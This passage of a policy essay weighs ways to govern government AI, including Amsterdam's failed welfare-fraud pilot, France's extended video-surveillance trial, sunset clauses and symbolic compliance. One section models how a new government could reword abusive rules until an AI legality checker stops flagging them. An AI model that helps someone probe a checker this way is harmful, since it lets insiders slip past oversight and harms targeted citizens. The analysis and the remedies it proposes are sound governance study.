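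The city also tested for bias, defining fairness as an equal risk of wrongful investigation for each group. In 2022 the first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. The city checked its caseworkers as well, which few agencies do before introducing a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. Data scientists then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from each group. After that, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

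From April to July 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed a closer look. Bias returned in the opposite direction, and Dutch people and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot.

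Both sides of the timing argument can cite this case. Preparation had not revealed the problem, so the city needed a trial to find it. But the trial was informative and fairly safe because the city had already decided to judge the model on bias and on whether it outperformed caseworkers, it already knew how well caseworkers performed, and a politician had to defend the project before the council.

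The pilot was also small. If about 3% of applications are fraudulent, as the city's welfare advisory council wrote, the pilot's 1,600 would include only about 48 fraudulent ones. The model was meant to flag major errors of any kind, which are presumably more common, but comparisons between groups would still have been uncertain. Project staff wanted about another 12 months, which was reasonable on statistical grounds. Groot Wassink had to make the political decision of whether more applicants should bear the risk while the city collected better data.

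### An experiment that keeps growing

France's trial of AI video surveillance has gone differently. A law of May 2023 let the authorities use software on security camera footage to detect preset types of event at large gatherings, including the 2024 Olympics. The permission was due to end on 31 March 2025, which the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2024) thought was already too long. When the government sought an extension to 2027, the think tank wrote that the trial was "never an experiment".

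Results from the Games were a weak reason for an extension. In *Prolonger l'expérimentation de la VSA est inefficace et liberticide !*, a written question to the interior minister, the deputy Abdelkader Lahmar pointed out that the evaluation committee had reported very mixed results. A review for the Assemblée nationale's law committee credited the Games' security success above all to the number of people deployed.

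Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N°907* (2026), a government proposal that deputies adopted in July, still moves the trial's end date to 31 December 2030, by which time it would have lasted more than seven and a half years. The amendment also extends the trial to events such as political summits, and to sites at permanent risk, which the interior minister can list. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of the resulting law. Félix Tréguer, a member of that digital rights group, had predicted something like this in TechRadar's *The 2024 Paris Olympics are gone*, calling the experiments "the first step towards the legalization of these technologies".

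The government justifies the expansion by saying that more varied and more frequent use will teach it more before the final evaluation. That may be true, but the same argument could justify extending any disappointing trial. The law does limit the software to preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, and it requires officials to suspend an authorisation if its conditions no longer hold. An authorisation for an event lasts a month and is renewable, but one for a site at permanent risk lasts as long as the permission for the cameras.

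The sunset clauses that Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes would give suppliers a reason to keep a system lawful and effective. But an end date doesn't protect anyone if parliament can keep extending it without good results, so each clause should also state what results a renewal requires. That would at least make it embarrassing to renew a system that had failed. For the benefits agency's fraud model, the clause might require that the model find more wrong claims than investigators working alone, without causing more blameless households to be investigated.

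### Sandboxes and rules that grow with risk

A regulatory sandbox is a trial under a regulator's supervision, unlike the closed technical environment in which Singapore's coding agents run. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the authority agree on a plan before testing starts. The authority can suspend the tests if nobody can reduce a serious risk, and it writes a report at the end. A developer who follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for harm to other people. It is still unknown whether sandboxes lead to fewer wrongful decisions, since a regulator can help a project comply with the law without measuring its errors.

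Another approach is to make the requirements stricter as the stakes rise, as Canada does with its impact levels. Bannister and Connolly observe that algorithms range "from the insignificant to the momentous", and want controls to match. Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts tasks by how much they vary and by whether a mistake could violate someone's rights. He thinks routine tasks with low stakes suit AI best. Routine tasks with high stakes are harder to judge than they look, because a reliable system encourages automation bias.

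| | Settled at the start | Worked out later | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Who checks the output, what counts as success, who can end it | Thresholds, staffing, training | Too few cases to judge, or real harm to participants |
| Regulatory sandbox | Test plan, supervisor, who pays for harm | Conditions for wider use | The regulator checks legality but not error rates |
| Sunset clause | Permitted purpose, end date, who can renew | Whether the system deserves renewal | Renewal becomes routine |
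| Requirements that grow with risk | Who classifies the system, minimum duties for each level | Extra duties if the use becomes riskier | Someone understates the risk, or nobody reviews it |

These approaches work better together. A low-risk tool might need only an owner and a rule about personal data, while a fraud model would need a pilot, an end date and a published test. Risk classification has to continue after launch, because staff who start out using a chatbot to polish emails may be using it to summarise care assessments within days.

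### When everyone has signed

Critics of formal arrangements expect them to become paperwork. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) describes symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts structures, documents or reviews that satisfy its regulator but hardly change what it does. Symbolic compliance predates AI. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how the personnel procedures that American employers adopted in response to antidiscrimination law could become detached from real reform. Ari Waldman later found the same pattern in company privacy programmes.

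*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and proposes that more regulatory pressure leads organisations to expand symbolic structures, such as ethics committees without a veto, faster than they expand their actual control over AI. This still needs testing, but it's plausible for an agency with a fixed compliance budget, where filling in forms leaves less time for checking cases.

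Smart Check had the support of Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, the consultancy that had proposed the childcare risk model. The welfare advisory council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients, did not support it but had no veto. If the process had ended there, it would have been a good example of symbolic compliance.

The usual reply to this objection is that audits, publication and a real power to stop keep an arrangement from becoming a formality. Amsterdam provides some support for each, though least for publication. The live test was an audit of results, and its findings were clear despite the paperwork. The city also gave journalists several versions of the model and data on its performance. They found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for. Groot Wassink could end the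 pilot whatever the earlier assessments had concluded.

The public register was much less useful. More than two years after the pilot, its entry marked Smart Check as out of use but still described the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. A reader would not learn that the pilot had failed to confirm this. *Bureaucratic Silences* warns that disclosure can create an appearance of accountability without addressing the underlying harm. Registers should therefore include test results, and agencies should have to update them when they stop using a system.

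### When a new government inherits the rules

Rules that work well under one government may help the next one do harm. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, develops this argument with a mathematical model.

Suppose a new government wants to direct tax investigations at its opponents while appearing to follow the law. In a traditional office, it would have to persuade many officials, some of whom might refuse or talk to the press. But if its predecessor built an AI system that checks whether proposed rules for choosing whom to investigate are legal, political staff can submit a rule and reword it until the system stops flagging it. Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what raises an alarm the "alignment surface". Staff can learn this boundary more easily when it is clear and consistent.

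In a simplified form, the chance that at least one harmful measure succeeds is

1 − (1 − a × b)ⁿ

where a is the chance that a draft passes and would do serious damage, b is the chance that it stays in force long enough to matter, and n is the number of attempts. Say a is 2% and b is 50%, so each attempt has a 1% chance. With 20 drafts at each of ten decision points, the government makes 200 attempts and has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If it could submit only five drafts at each point, the chance would fall to 39%. If courts instead acted so quickly that only one harmful measure in ten lasted, it would be 33%. Doing both would bring it down to about 10%.

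More standardised rules can therefore help at first and do damage later. Using invented figures again, suppose that under loose rules, open lawbreaking has a 40% chance of succeeding and abuse within the rules has a 10% chance. The overall risk is 46%. Better records and clearer rules might change these chances to 10% and 20%, cutting the overall risk to 28%. If still more standardisation changes them to 5% and 40%, the overall risk rises to 43%, because little open lawbreaking was left to prevent.

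Peterson has no data, and the result depends on assuming that consistent review helps insiders more than it narrows the grey areas of the law. Peterson acknowledges in an appendix that the effect can disappear if those areas shrink fast enough. Repeated attempts might also alert a suspicious reviewer, which the formula leaves out. Still, something similar happened without AI or a change of government when Robodebt's Cabinet proposal did not mention income averaging.

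This argument makes timing more important, because governments can expand AI faster than they can create independent reviewers and quick remedies. A later government that wants to repair the system will probably do so only partly, since rebuilding is expensive. Peterson recommends limiting who can learn from the reviewer's feedback, separating the people who evaluate a measure from those who carry it out, and providing fast remedies. None of this requires keeping secrets from the public. In the model, better records for overseers always reduce the risk, and the danger comes from giving political staff unlimited private rehearsals.

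### Decisions that some people would keep from AI altogether

Some critics think no arrangement could make certain uses acceptable. Amsterdam's welfare advisory council wrote in March 2022 that the Smart Check experiment affected people's fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought it wrong to use data on past behaviour to judge what citizens would do in future. He also doubted that the city could correct the model's bias, because making it fair to migrants overall might leave it unfair to migrant women, and correcting that might leave it unfair to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

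Despite its title, *How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied* (2026) accepts that AI may help officials if they are well educated and work under democratic conditions. But it argues that AI can never have priority in decisions about matters more important than efficiency, such as democracy, however accurate it becomes. Mackenzie-Gray Scott's objection depends more on accuracy. He rejects AI for varied, high-stakes tasks partly because it makes frequent mistakes on them, so better test results might answer part of his objection.

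Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which offering benefit recipients a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and didn't change their basic rejection of it. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. This is a problem for Green's proposal to let an elected body approve an algorithm, because most of those voting will never have claimed benefits.

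The best argument against refusing a model is that the agency keeps its existing process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which was also biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the advisory council, agrees that it was biased and replies that the council had always said so. An agency that refuses a model still has to fix the process it keeps, but the city has several times postponed the report it promised on its caseworkers' biases.

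A refusal is also more useful if it comes early. Amsterdam's elected council heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it. She thought the money might have paid for more personal contact with the people the city was trying to reach.

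De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would use much of the same data and would also make mistakes, but a mistake would mean an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.
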